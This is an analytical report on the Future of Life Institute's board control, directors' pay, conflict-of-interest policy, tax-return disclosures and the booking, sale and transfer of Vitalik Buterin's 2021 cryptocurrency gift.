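# Leadership, board control and financial transparency at the Future of Life Institute

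## The Institute, its founders and how American charities are governed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). It funds research, presses governments for regulation and campaigns in the media. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded it in 2014, according to *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that May, according to FLI's *Our history*, and incorporated the charity in Pennsylvania.

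All five founders have worked as researchers or engineers. The Institute publishes a short biography of each, titled *Max Tegmark*, *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, *Anthony Aguirre*, *Jaan Tallinn* and *Victoria Krakovna* (the tax returns spell her first name Viktoriya). Tegmark, the chair, is an MIT professor who does research in physics and AI and wrote the bestseller *Life 3.0*. Chita-Tegmark, the board secretary, trained in psychology and studies how people interact with robots at Tufts University. She is married to Tegmark and, in a question-and-answer profile for the Institute, credits "my husband, Max Tegmark" with drawing her into the subject. Aguirre, the president and chief executive, is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who helped create the forecasting site Metaculus. Before FLI, he and Tegmark founded another nonprofit, the Foundational Questions Institute. Tallinn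 was a founding engineer of Skype and of the file-sharing service Kazaa, and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He now invests in start-ups and gives money to organizations that work on catastrophic risk. Krakovna, who co-founded FLI as a graduate student, has a Harvard doctorate in statistics and machine learning and researches AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

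FLI's early work centered on conferences, open letters and grants. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists, and later that year it opened a grant program for AI safety research with seed money from Elon Musk. A second conference, in 2017, produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI. The same year FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons. Its best-known action was a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes policy, media work and grantmaking as continuing activities, and policy has become the largest by headcount. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed 40 staff, 22 of them on the policy team.

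FLI was small for most of its first decade. The news organization ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects figures from FLI's tax returns, lists expenses of $2.7 million in 2016, $2.0 million in 2017, $3.0 million in 2018, $1.3 million in 2019 and under $0.5 million in 2020. FLI reported no wages in any of those years.

In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a gift to FLI that greatly increased its funds. Contributions rose from $481,825 in 2020 to $670.5 million in 2021, nearly 1,400 times as much. That year FLI also announced a $25 million grant program, more than twice its total spending until then. How five founders run a charity with a budget of a million or two matters mainly to its donors and staff. But because FLI received hundreds of millions, and most of what remained of the money left its own accounts in 2022,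 it matters much more who decides where the money goes, whether those people benefit from it, and who could stop them if they chose badly.

### Who governs a charity

A US charity has no owners or shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit, so legal control rests with its board of directors. Some charities, such as professional societies, have members who elect the board. In a charity without voting members, the sitting directors choose their own successors and renew their own terms, and nobody outside the board can vote to remove them. Donors do not gain a vote by giving. Unless a donor attaches conditions in advance, the board decides how to use the gift, and FLI calls Buterin's contribution unconditional.

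State law limits that freedom. *Governance of Charitable Organizations* (2007), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine on draft guidance from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), identifies a director's basic obligations as the duty of care and the duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the attention a sensible person would give in the same post, such as reading the accounts, asking questions and attending meetings. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the charity's interests ahead of their own. A director who owns an office building, for instance, may breach this duty by voting for the charity to rent a floor there on terms that favour the director.

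Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule, and the IRS's *EO Determinations CPE-GOVERNANCE* (2009), a training text for tax officials, lists it among the basics of governance, along with board size and term limits. A grant is therefore rarely a legal wrong just because it achieves nothing, though it may well be one if it enriches a director.

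Enforcement falls to state attorneys general and the IRS. An attorney general can investigate a charity and sue its directors on the public's behalf. The IRS can tax insiders who take excessive benefits and, in extreme cases, revoke the charity's tax exemption. But it has little say over a board's make-up. In its *Governance and Related Topics*, the IRS acknowledges that tax law "generally does not mandate particular management structures", and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the agency has no authority to enforce most of the practices it recommends, because nonprofit governance is mostly a matter for the states. Federal tax law generally does not set the size of a charity's board or limit how long its directors serve.

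### Public charities, private foundations and the bodies around them

Federal tax law classifies charities as public charities or private foundations, largely according to where their money comes from. A food bank that lives on thousands of small gifts is a public charity, while a fund that one family endowed and controls is usually a private foundation. Congress wrote stricter rules for private foundations because a charity with a single patron may lack the scrutiny that many supporters provide. Private foundations may do almost no business with their own insiders, must pay out roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year, and must make their donors' names public.

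The usual way to qualify as a public charity is to pass a public support test. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), at least one-third of a charity's total support must come from governments, the general public and other public charities, measured over the current year and the four before it. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10 percent if other circumstances point the same way. The IRS looks, for example, at whether the charity continuously raises money from the public and whether its governing body "represents the broad interests of the public". (A second test suits charities that earn their keep, such as a museum with ticket sales, because it counts income from their charitable activities.)

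The test also counts a private donor's gifts as public support only up to 2 percent of total support, and the IRS treats spouses and certain other relatives as one donor. In an IRS example, the cap is $12,000, which implies total support of $600,000. A foundation in the example gives $80,000 over the five years, but only $12,000 of it counts as public support.

The cap is why one enormous gift can endanger a charity's status. Suppose a charity raises an amount *P* over five years in small gifts, all of them under the cap, and one person then gives *G*. Total support is *P* + *G*. Public support is *P* plus 2 percent of the total, so the public share is

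*P* / (*P* + *G*) + 2%.

With $10 million in small gifts and one gift of $90 million, the share is 12 percent, which is too low for the one-third test but high enough for the charity to argue that it passes the 10 percent version. If the single gift is $990 million, the share drops to 3 percent and the charity fails both. A charity fails the one-third test if one gift is more than about 2.2 times everything else combined, and fails the 10 percent test too if the gift is more than 11.5 times everything else. FLI's contributions in 2021 were 85 times the total for the previous four years. A gift stays in the calculation for five years, so money that arrived in 2021 still counts on the return for 2025. A charity that fails both tests and fits no other class of public charity becomes a private foundation.

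A charity may exclude an "unusual grant" from both the public support and the total in this calculation, as the accounting firm EY (2021) explains. The donor must be disinterested, the charity's publicly supported nature must have attracted the gift, and the gift must be unexpectedly large and big enough to threaten the charity's status. The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, gives the example of a $100 million bequest to an animal shelter with $20 million in yearly revenue. The shelter still reports the bequest as revenue on its tax return, but can exclude it from the calculation so that it does not turn the shelter into a private foundation.

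Other charities avoid the support test entirely because they are supporting organizations. These count as public charities because of a close tie to another public charity, even if all their money comes from one person. FLI's accounts for 2025 place FLI itself in this class. The IRS's *Supporting organizations* distinguishes three types by the nature of the tie:

- **Type I** is like a subsidiary. The supported charity typically has the power to appoint most of the supporting organization's board. The Lawyers Alliance's *Supporting Organizations Legal Alert* uses a university and its press as an example.
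- **Type II** is like a sibling. The same people control both bodies, as when a museum's trustees also make up the board of a separate fund that holds its endowment.
- **Type III** has a looser tie. A supporting organization of this type must send its supported charities a yearly notice and show that it responds to their needs. Some Type III organizations must also pay out a minimum each year: 85 percent of the previous year's adjusted net income or 3.5 percent of the value of their assets, whichever is greater.

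Type I and Type II organizations have no such payout rule and can hold their money for as long as their boards see fit. All three types must pass a control test. "Disqualified persons" may not control a supporting organization, directly or indirectly, and the term generally covers anyone who has given more than 2 percent of its total support, as well as that person's family, according to The Tax Adviser. People who are disqualified only because they help manage the organization do not count. The test would bar a fund whose main donor and the donor's children held most of the board seats, but not one whose directors also run the charity it supports.

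A Type II organization and the charity it supports also count as related organizations on the tax return. A related organization is one that controls the charity filing the return, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same people. So if three of one charity's five directors also form a majority on a second charity's board, the two are related, even if they have different names, addresses and missions.

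Money can also pass through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. Once a donor puts money into the account, the sponsor legally owns it and the donor can claim the tax deduction. The donor recommends grants from the account, perhaps years later, and the sponsor nearly always agrees. The eventual recipient's records may show only the sponsor's name. The Council on Foundations' *Determining Supporting Organization Status* warns that donor-advised funds, like private foundations, must follow special rules when they make grants to certain supporting organizations.

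### What Form 990 reveals, and when

Nearly all public financial detail about an American charity comes from Form 990, the annual return that most public charities must file and anyone may read. The IRS redesigned it in 2008 to collect much more information, as the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Clarifies Corporate Governance Questions for Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2011) recounts. The main form gives the charity's revenue, expenses and assets, the names and pay of its directors and officers, and its answers to questions about its board, including how many directors are independent.

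The schedules give the details. Schedule A states the grounds for the charity's public charity status and, if it relies on a support test, shows the calculation. Schedule I covers grants within the United States and is usually the best guide to where a grantmaker's money went, because the charity must name each organization that received more than $5,000. Schedule J breaks down the pay of the highest-paid people. Schedule L covers loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, and Schedule R lists related organizations and certain transactions with them.

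Some gaps in the public record, such as donors' names, result from the rules rather than from the charity's choices. Charities must still report their contributors' names and addresses to the IRS, according to the agency's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). But under the rules described in the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a public charity does not have to show those names to anyone else. Outsiders know that the 2021 gift came from Buterin because he and FLI have both been open about it.

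The names of foreign grantees are also missing from Schedule F, the part of the return that covers activity abroad. An early draft of the schedule would have required them, but charities objected that publication could put their workers and partners in dangerous places at risk. The IRS can't redact parts of a return unless a statute allows it, so it dropped the names from the form, as it explained in *Schedule F, Statement of Activities Outside the United States* (2007). The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) still requires filers to leave the identifying columns blank and give only the region, purpose, amount and form of each grant. A payment to a charity in Brussels, for example, appears as a sum sent to "Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)". If the recipient is a related organization, its name should appear on Schedule R, but a reader has to match the two entries.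 A missing grantee name on Schedule F is therefore not evidence that a charity is hiding something.

Form 990 also becomes public only after a long delay. A charity that uses the calendar year must file by May 15 of the following year, and the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* describes an automatic six-month extension for those that ask. A transfer made in January can therefore remain undisclosed until November of the next year, some 22 months later, and databases take time to add new returns. In March 2026 the latest FLI return on ProPublica's site was for 2024. ProPublica cautions that its pages may miss amended returns and that its summary figures cover only part of a full return.

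### Audits, statements, reporting and testimony

A charity fills in its own Form 990, and the IRS publishes the form without first checking the figures. In an audit, an outside accountant tests some of them. In their report in the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, dated June 16, 2026, the auditors concluded that the statements present FLI's finances fairly in all material respects, after examining evidence "on a test basis". They describe their assurance as high but not absolute, and warn that fraud is harder to detect than error because it may involve collusion or forgery. They give no opinion on whether FLI's internal controls work.

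An audit is good evidence that the totals are right and that the accounts disclose what accounting rules require, including dealings with related parties. Auditors do not judge whether the spending was wise, the salaries fair or the board independent. Audited accounts can also be less specific than a tax return. The notes to FLI's 2025 accounts record payments to "one member of the Board of Directors" without naming the person, whereas Form 990 lists directors' pay by name. An audit normally covers one organization's accounts, so the balance sheet can omit a sister charity's assets without any error by the auditors, even if that charity holds most of the money.

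An organization's own account of itself is the natural source for its policies, its reasons and the posts that people hold. It is less reliable on anything the organization would rather play down, and it can be out of date. Aguirre's biography is headed "President and CEO", but the text beneath still calls him executive director and secretary of the board. Some claims are also hard for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that Buterin "has no formal or informal role in our decision-making". Board lists could contradict the claim about a formal role, but no tax schedule could settle whether he has an informal one, so readers have to decide whether to trust the Institute on that point.

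Reporters can sometimes learn more, because they can question several people and obtain letters or emails that charities aren't legally required to publish. A published document can prove that an offer or promise existed. A claim from an unnamed source is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on what the source could have known and whether the organization had a chance to reply. Opponents of a charity often do similar research, and their interest in the result is a reason to check their figures against the charity's tax returns, but not to ignore them.

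Testimony from people who were present is often the only evidence about private discussions. It is most reliable on admissions that hurt the speaker and on plain facts that the speaker knows first-hand and has no reason to distort, such as Chita-Tegmark's mention of her marriage. It is much less reliable on motives, especially once a decision has drawn criticism. Tax returns can show how much a charity transferred to an organization in a given year, and minutes, if the charity releases them, can show who voted for the transfer. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the directors choose to tell them about the reasons for the vote.

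## Who controls the board, and what its members are paid

The same five people have governed FLI since 2014, and its tax returns have never listed a director from outside that group. Their officer roles have changed several times, and since 2021 FLI has paid some of the five.

### Offices over time

| Year | Tegmark | Chita-Tegmark | Aguirre | Krakovna | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | President | Treasurer | Director | Secretary | Director |
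| 2020 | President | Treasurer | Secretary | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2021 | President | Treasurer | Secretary | Director | Director |
| 2022 | President | Treasurer | Secretary and executive director | Director | Director |
| 2023 | President | Secretary | Treasurer and executive director | Director | Director |
| 2024 | President | Secretary | Secretary and executive director | Director | Director |
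| September 2026 | Chair | Secretary | President and chief executive | Director | Director |

The offices up to 2024 come from ProPublica's copies of the tax returns, and those for 2026 come from the Future of Life Institute's team page. The 2020 list seems to have left out Tallinn and Krakovna by mistake. Both were listed again a year later, and Tallinn has served on the board since its founding, according to the institute's finances page.

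FLI had no paid managers at first. Volunteers ran it and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us*. The return for 2022 is the first to list anyone as executive director, and Aguirre has run the organization day to day since then.

Tegmark and Aguirre took their newest titles some time between late April 2025 and September 2026. Tegmark signed the Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) as president and Aguirre signed as executive director, and both kept those titles in FLI's report for 2024. A Singapore government website still listed Tegmark as president on April 26, 2025. The 2025 accounts, which the auditors signed in June 2026, refer to FLI's "current Executive Director". This might mean the titles changed late in that period, but some of FLI's web pages also still use Aguirre's old title, so the accounts may simply have kept it too. The change gave Aguirre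 the senior executive title for a job he was already doing and did not alter anyone's vote.

### Votes and independence

Broadly, directors fail the Form 990 test of independence if the charity or a related organization employs them, pays them more than $10,000 a year for other work, or has certain reportable dealings with them or their families. According to Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes data from charities' returns, FLI counted two of its five directors as independent on its 2024 return. FLI did not have to name the two, but they are almost certainly Tallinn and Krakovna, the only directors who have never received pay.

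This test is narrow. A director can donate to a charity and still count as independent, as Tallinn presumably does. The test also doesn't cover jobs with unrelated employers, such as Krakovna's at Google's AI laboratory, even though FLI refuses donations from large technology companies.

The 2024 return also states that the "Board president and treasurer have a family relationship", although FLI listed two secretaries and no treasurer that year. The Lightcone Foundation's return for 2022, when Chita-Tegmark was treasurer, has the same sentence, so someone probably copied it from an earlier return without checking the titles. FLF's return for 2022, also on Civic Intelligence, states that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married.

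Charities report how many of their own directors are independent, and two of FLI's affiliates gave different numbers for the same board. In 2022 FLF and the Lightcone Foundation had the same four directors: Tegmark, Chita-Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn. FLF reported all four as independent, while the Lightcone Foundation reported one in its return, which is also on Civic Intelligence. FLI paid three of the four that year, and both affiliates treated FLI as a related organization, so only the Lightcone Foundation's count fits the test for independence. FLF also reported that its directors received no pay from related organizations. FLI's own count looks right, but these self-reported counts need checking against the pay data before anyone relies on them.

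In 2024 FLI told the IRS that it had no members, that no one outside the board could elect its directors, and that the board's decisions did not need anyone else's approval.

If the board decides by simple majority, a motion before all five directors needs three votes. If Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark vote together, they need one more director to pass a motion, and a motion they oppose passes only if the other three all support it. Only the board's minutes could show whether the couple vote together. Tallinn and Krakovna would also need a third director to pass or block a motion.

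### Pay since 2021

FLI's officers were unpaid until 2021, when Aguirre received $62,118 for what FLI reported as 15 hours a week. According to Intellispect, another site that summarizes tax returns, Tegmark also worked 15 hours a week and Chita-Tegmark worked 10, both without pay.

| Year | Tegmark | Aguirre | Chita-Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2021 | $0 | $62,118 | $0 |
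| 2022 | $466,421 | $391,144 | $91,827 |
| 2023 | $409,755 from a related organization | $466,686 | $27,077 |
| 2024 | $457,840 from a related organization | $474,839 | $0 |

These figures come from ProPublica's copies of the returns and exclude benefits and similar extras, which added $26,903 to Aguirre's total in 2023 and $38,783 in 2024. Tallinn and Krakovna received nothing in any year.

Directors' pay changed sharply in 2022, the year after Buterin's gift. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark together received $558,248, and Aguirre's salary brought the directors' total to $949,392, or 46 percent of FLI's wage bill. The best-paid employee not on the board, policy director Mark Brakel, received $138,654 plus $29,667 in other compensation. FLI took in only $21,898 in contributions that year, so the money for these salaries almost certainly came from the 2021 gift or income on it.

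The founders were also working more. According to Civic Intelligence's page on Tegmark, FLI reported that he worked 33 hours a week in 2022, up from 15 the year before. The founders had built the organization over seven years without drawing a salary. Whether the new pay was reasonable depends on what similar charities pay for similar work.

### The missing payer

From 2023, Tegmark's pay no longer came from FLI. FLI reported it in the column for pay from related organizations, which has no space for the payer's name. Schedule J also groups related organizations together, so readers can identify the payer only if the charity adds a note. The Lightcone Foundation added a note for 2022 explaining that the pay it reported for its directors came from FLI, which had set the amounts "according to its policies".

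The payer for 2023 and 2024 has to be inferred. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a related charity that Tegmark leads, was one candidate, but its 2024 return shows no direct pay to him. The return repeats the figure of $457,840, apparently because the foundation was also reporting money from a related organization.

FLF is the most likely payer. FLI's 2025 accounts show that at the end of the year it owed FLF $430,343 for consulting fees that FLF had paid on its behalf. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 and 2023 show similar debts to related parties, of $286,738 and $246,251. If FLF paid Tegmark and then billed FLI, that would explain both the debts and the column in which his pay appears. This evidence is circumstantial, because the accounts do not name the consultant or rule out the Lightcone Foundation as the payer.

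Because related charities report one another's payments, the same salary can appear on several returns. Adding up Tegmark's pay across all the charities he leads would count some of it twice.

FLI reported that Tegmark worked 16 hours a week in 2024, down from 33 in 2023. He earned nearly as much as Aguirre, for whom FLI reported 38 hours a week. FLI reported no more than three hours a week at related organizations for anyone on its list. Charities estimate these hours themselves, so the comparison is only rough.

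In 2025 FLI paid one director $333,185 in consulting fees and spent $470,826 on payroll for another, without naming either in its accounts. The employee is almost certainly Aguirre, whose 2024 salary was very close to the payroll figure. The consultant is most likely Tegmark, the only other director who was paid in 2024. If so, he may have earned more than $333,185, because a related organization could also have paid him. FLI's Form 990 for 2025 should show who was paid and how much.

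### Who sets the pay

FLI told the IRS that a subcommittee of independent directors decided pay in 2024. FLI had only two independent directors, so the subcommittee had at most two members. FLI reported that each of the two worked one hour a week.

According to the return, they compared pay with that for similar jobs at US nonprofits of similar size and with what the person had earned in previous employment. The first comparison is standard practice. Previous earnings are a weaker guide, because they show what it might take to attract a particular person rather than what the job is worth. FLI's written policy calls for data on similar organizations, similar positions and regional pay. It does not mention previous salary, although its list is not exhaustive.

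### The conflict-of-interest policy

FLI's finances page links to the institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), which is meant to keep directors from deciding matters in which they have a stake. The board adopted the policy on February 24, 2024, so it doesn't show what rules applied in 2022, when FLI began paying Tegmark and moved most of its money. FLI may have had an earlier policy.

Under clauses 1 and 2, the policy supplements state and federal law, and nobody may use a position at FLI to benefit themselves, their friends or their relatives, or to advance an outside agenda. This general standard applies even where the detailed procedures don't.

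Clause 3 defines an "interested person" as a director, officer, committee member or employee. A potential conflict exists when an outside interest or duty might influence that person's judgment, or might appear to. It becomes an actual conflict when the interest is so substantial that nobody could reasonably expect independent judgment. The clause's common examples include decisions about one's own pay and deals with a company that one owns or works for. Conflicts may also arise when FLI deals with an interested person's close relative or domestic partner, so a contract for Tegmark raises at least a potential conflict for Chita-Tegmark.

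The same clause makes an exception for joint projects with other organizations, which do not create a conflict just because an FLI director also holds a position at the partner organization. The board must look at the partnership more closely, using a separate policy on cooperatively developed projects. This matters because FLI's directors run several other charities, including one that received $3.25 million from FLI in 2021.

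Under clause 4, directors who become aware of a potential conflict of interest must tell the board and give it the relevant facts. If they don't, a colleague who knows should raise it. The director concerned may give their view, but must then leave while the others discuss and vote on whether a conflict exists. If they find one, the director may again provide information but must leave for the vote on the deal. The remaining directors must consider whether the deal is fair and in FLI's interest, and whether FLI could reasonably get better terms.

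Clause 5 is stricter about pay. When the board sets pay for a director or another influential person, it must exclude anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from FLI, "directly or indirectly". Aguirre therefore can't vote on Tegmark's fee while Tegmark votes on Aguirre's salary. The board must use comparative data and record its reasons, who was present and the vote. It may delegate the task to a committee of disinterested people.

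Clause 5 also lets FLI's board allow another organization to set the pay of employees the two share, if the board first determines that the other organization has and follows a sound pay policy. This provision could have applied to Tegmark's pay in 2023 and 2024. If it did, the safeguard was only as strong as the related organization's board, and FLI's directors held most of the seats on the boards of FLF and the Lightcone Foundation in 2022.

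The remaining clauses deal with checks and records. FLI must periodically review its pay and partnerships (clause 6) and may use outside experts (clause 7). The secretary or a delegate must keep minutes that name anyone with a conflict and record the votes (clause 8). The secretary is Chita-Tegmark, who is married to the director whose pay is most likely to create a conflict. Each year everyone covered must sign a statement listing the organizations they lead, own or work for that have dealings with FLI (clause 9).

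The policy sets no penalty for failing to declare a conflict and does not require FLI to publish anything. Some of its cross-references are also off by one, perhaps because an earlier draft had another clause. For example, clause 6 cites "Section 6" for the pay rules, which are in clause 5.

FLI reported that it identified no conflicts of interest in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that lists directors' pay as one of the most frequent sources of conflict. FLI paid Aguirre more than $500,000 that year, including benefits. The board may have reasoned that no conflict arose because the independent directors handled his pay. The statement may also be stock wording, since the Lightcone Foundation's return for 2022 contains the same sentence with a different year.

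### Does a quorum survive?

A quorum is the minimum number of directors who must take part for a decision to be valid. Suppose FLI's board has to approve a salary for Aguirre and a consulting contract for Tegmark. Under clause 5, both men must stay out of both decisions if each gets a substantial part of his income from FLI. Chita-Tegmark must also stay out if her husband's fee counts as indirect income for her. If all three stay out, only Tallinn and Krakovna can take part.

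The policy has no quorum rule, so whether the board can decide depends on FLI's bylaws and state law. A quorum is usually a majority of the board, which is three of FLI's five directors. If only the directors who stay in the room count toward the quorum, the board is one short and can't decide.

Pennsylvania's nonprofit law allows a board to count directors with a conflict toward the quorum, and a majority of the disinterested directors to approve a deal even if they are too few to form a quorum themselves. Tallinn and Krakovna could therefore make a valid decision with the other three directors out of the room, but both would have to agree. A pay committee made up of the same two people would also need both votes. The only check on pay would then be two people who founded the organization with the colleagues whose pay they are setting.

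In 2022 every FLI director except Krakovna also sat on the boards of two affiliates, FLF and the Lightcone Foundation. If directors were barred from voting on transfers between FLI and an affiliate whose board they also sat on, only Krakovna could have voted. For joint projects, the exception in clause 3 of the 2024 policy avoids this result, but it also lets directors vote on matters involving other organizations they help run.

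### Insider transactions on Schedule L

Among FLI's returns from 2014 to 2024, ProPublica's page on FLI labels only the 2022 return "Reported conflict of interest transactions". The label indicates that FLI reported on Schedule L at least one transaction with an insider, but it does not include the parties or the amount.

Charities commonly make an entry on Schedule L because they paid a director's relative, and FLI paid Chita-Tegmark $91,827 that year. But the reason could also be a loan to an officer, a grant that benefits an insider or a purchase from a director's company. The entry is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. For 2024, FLI answered no to the questions about excess benefits, loans to insiders, grants to them and business dealings with them or their families.

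### The argument over founder control

In its general governance guidance, the IRS cautions against boards like FLI's. It warns that a small board may not represent a broad enough public interest, and advises that employees, or people who lack independence because of family or business ties, should not dominate a board of any size. In 2022, three of FLI's five directors drew salaries, and two of those three were married to each other.

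The danger is that a bad decision could go unchallenged even if no one breaks the law. Suppose the president backs a failing project. The director best placed to object may be either his wife, or a chief executive who has worked with him since before FLI existed, or one of two part-time directors who can't win a vote on their own. Because the directors choose their own successors, they can keep a mistaken strategy going for a long time.

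Donors often provide a check that a board does not, because they can stop giving. In 2024, FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of its finances page. That was about half a percent of what it spent, so FLI could have carried on almost unchanged if all of those donors had stopped giving.

Family ties have also caused public suspicion. During a dispute over a proposed grant to a Swedish newspaper's foundation, Tegmark had to explain on the EA Forum that his brother had published articles in the paper but had never worked there or received money from it. A charity with more independent directors could have shown that people outside the family had judged the proposal.

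FLI sees its independence from donors as a strength. On its finances page, it credits Buterin's gift with providing "long-term stability" and helping guarantee the independence it needs to pursue its mission without compromise. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. In FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025), Tegmark and Aguirre thank supporters for helping it stay independent and speak "necessary truths".

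These arguments support having a secure source of money, but they don't by themselves support founder control. A supporter could add that a charity's wealth gives outsiders a reason to seek control of it. If FLI opened its board, people with ties to AI companies might join and slowly soften its positions, whereas the founders have kept the same broad mission for more than a decade. This concern is serious because much of the field's expertise is inside the companies that FLI criticizes. But the present board already has a tie to the industry, since Krakovna works at DeepMind.

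Speed is another possible advantage, though probably a small one. Five people who know each other well can agree on a response faster than a large board of strangers, which could matter if the race toward artificial general intelligence "shows no signs of slowing", as Tegmark and Aguirre wrote in the 2024 annual report. FLI published its pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. But a chief executive can usually publish a letter or hire a lobbyist without waiting for a board vote. Boards matter most for slower decisions, such as where to keep an endowment or how much to pay the president, and a few weeks' delay does little harm there.

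FLI has changed how it describes the board's role. On its earlier finances page, FLI said that the board and staff decided policy positions, and named Tallinn as the only donor who influenced those positions. On the current page, it says that staff develop the positions and the board makes sure they fit the mission, while Tallinn takes part "as one of five directors" under the same conflict rules as the others. The new wording gives staff a larger role, but Tallinn's vote is unchanged.

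Much of the case for founder control would still hold if FLI added two unpaid directors with no ties to the founders. The founders would keep five of seven seats, enough to protect the mission against any newcomer. Four of the seven directors, including two founders, would be independent, and pay decisions would no longer depend on just two people.

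## Tax returns on the 2021 gift and the transfers of 2022

FLI's net assets rose from $2.4 million at the start of 2021 to $537.1 million at the end of that year, then fell to $11.6 million by the end of 2022. The table gives the figures for both years in millions of dollars, taken from the tax returns on ProPublica's site.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the start | 2.4 | 537.1 |
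| Gifts received | 670.5 | 0.02 |
| Dividends and interest | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Loss on assets sold | −123.6 | −90.0 |
| Other changes in value | 1.2 | −60.8 |
| Grants and running costs | −16.1 | −379.0 |
| Net assets at the end | 537.1 | 11.6 |

The line for other changes in value is the amount needed to make each year add up, and small gaps come from rounding.

### How FLI recorded and sold the gift

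Buterin made his gift to FLI in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. He had not bought the tokens; they arrived in his wallet during a craze for such coins in 2021, according to *Vitalik Buterin Explains $500M SHIB Gift, Pushes Back on AI Regulation Campaigns*, an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

A charity records a non-cash gift at its fair value on the day it arrives. For a traded token, that is usually the market price multiplied by the number of tokens. FLI reported $665,882,523 in non-cash gifts on its 2021 return, according to Intellispect's summary. Almost all of that was presumably Buterin's tokens. FLI also reported $4.6 million in cash gifts.

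The market price can badly overstate what a large holding will sell for, because it is only what buyers will pay for the next few tokens. Suppose a charity receives 100 million tokens when the price is $1, and records a gift of $100 million. It then sells them in four equal batches, and each sale pushes the price down by 10 cents. The batches sell at $1, 90 cents, 80 cents and 70 cents, which raises $85 million in total. On its tax return the charity will report a gift of $100 million and a loss of $15 million, even though it could never have sold the tokens for $100 million.

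FLI lost $123.6 million on sales in 2021, or about 19 percent of the booked value. The return gives only the total, but some of the loss probably came from the size of FLI's own sales and some from falls in the wider market before it sold.

The amount FLI received for the tokens is less certain. If it sold all of them in 2021, and the whole loss came from those sales, it received $542.3 million. But at the end of the year FLI had $123.9 million in "other assets", which could include unsold tokens. If that entire amount was unsold Shiba Inu, the rest of the tokens brought in only about $418 million. FLI reported digital assets as savings on a later return, so the $68.5 million it reported as savings for 2021 could also include unsold tokens, which would lower the figure further.

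The press often cites a figure of "about $500 million", which is an estimate of proceeds and so should be lower than the booked value. Reports differ on whose proceeds it covers. *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from BingX, another cryptocurrency exchange, gives it as the amount raised from the tokens that FLI received. The article on MEXC's website gives it as the total for FLI and CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid-19 relief fund to which Buterin also gave Shiba Inu.

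BingX's version fits the tax return better. FLI alone had $537.1 million at the end of 2021, nearly all of it from the gift, so a combined total of $500 million could be right only if FLI still held many unsold tokens. Either way, the sum was many times the $10 million to $25 million that Buterin says he expected FLI to cash out.

All three figures can therefore be right. The gift was worth $665.9 million at the price on the day of the gift, and FLI probably sold it for between $400 million and $550 million. After other income and expenses, FLI ended the year with $537.1 million in net assets. The first figure, the booked value, is the least useful for judging how much FLI could have spent.

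### The investment losses of 2022

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023, which come with a summary of income and spending, show that FLI started 2022 with $537,063,467. That year it received $4,379,412 in gifts, dividends and interest, spent $379,039,053 and lost $150,826,323 on its investments, which left it with $11,577,503.

FLI spent $372.7 million on grants and $6.3 million on its own programs and management. Its investment loss was nearly 24 times the amount it spent on programs and management.

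The 2021 return gives a rough idea of what FLI owned when the losses began. About 15 percent of its assets were in cash and savings. Another 62 percent, or $335.0 million, was in "other securities", a line that mostly covers investments without a public market, such as stakes in hedge funds and private companies. Nearly all the rest was "other assets", at $123.9 million. FLI reported no publicly traded securities. These labels are too broad to show which funds or currencies it held, but charities have to itemize large holdings of other securities and other assets on Schedule D of the return.

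Almost any mix of risky investments would have lost money in 2022. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, fell by 19 percent, and bitcoin lost nearly two-thirds of its value. If the other securities had fallen by 20 percent and the other assets were cryptocurrencies that fell by 65 percent, FLI would have lost about $148 million, very close to the actual figure. Other combinations would fit too, and FLI's holdings changed during the year. For example, it gave away $112.6 million in publicly traded securities, although it had reported none at the end of 2021.

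FLI took $90.0 million of the loss by selling assets for less than their book value. The remaining $60.8 million was on assets it did not sell. FLI had only $11.4 million in investments left at the end of the year, and these would have had to fall by more than 80 percent to account for all of that $60.8 million. FLI probably gave away most of the unsold assets after they had lost value. This fits the transfer of securities to the Lightcone Foundation, which lost a further $5.6 million on its investments before the end of the year.

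FLI lost about $274 million on sales and investments over the two years, or 41 percent of the gift's booked value. It spent $16.1 million in 2021, so falling prices reduced the gift far more than FLI's charitable work did.

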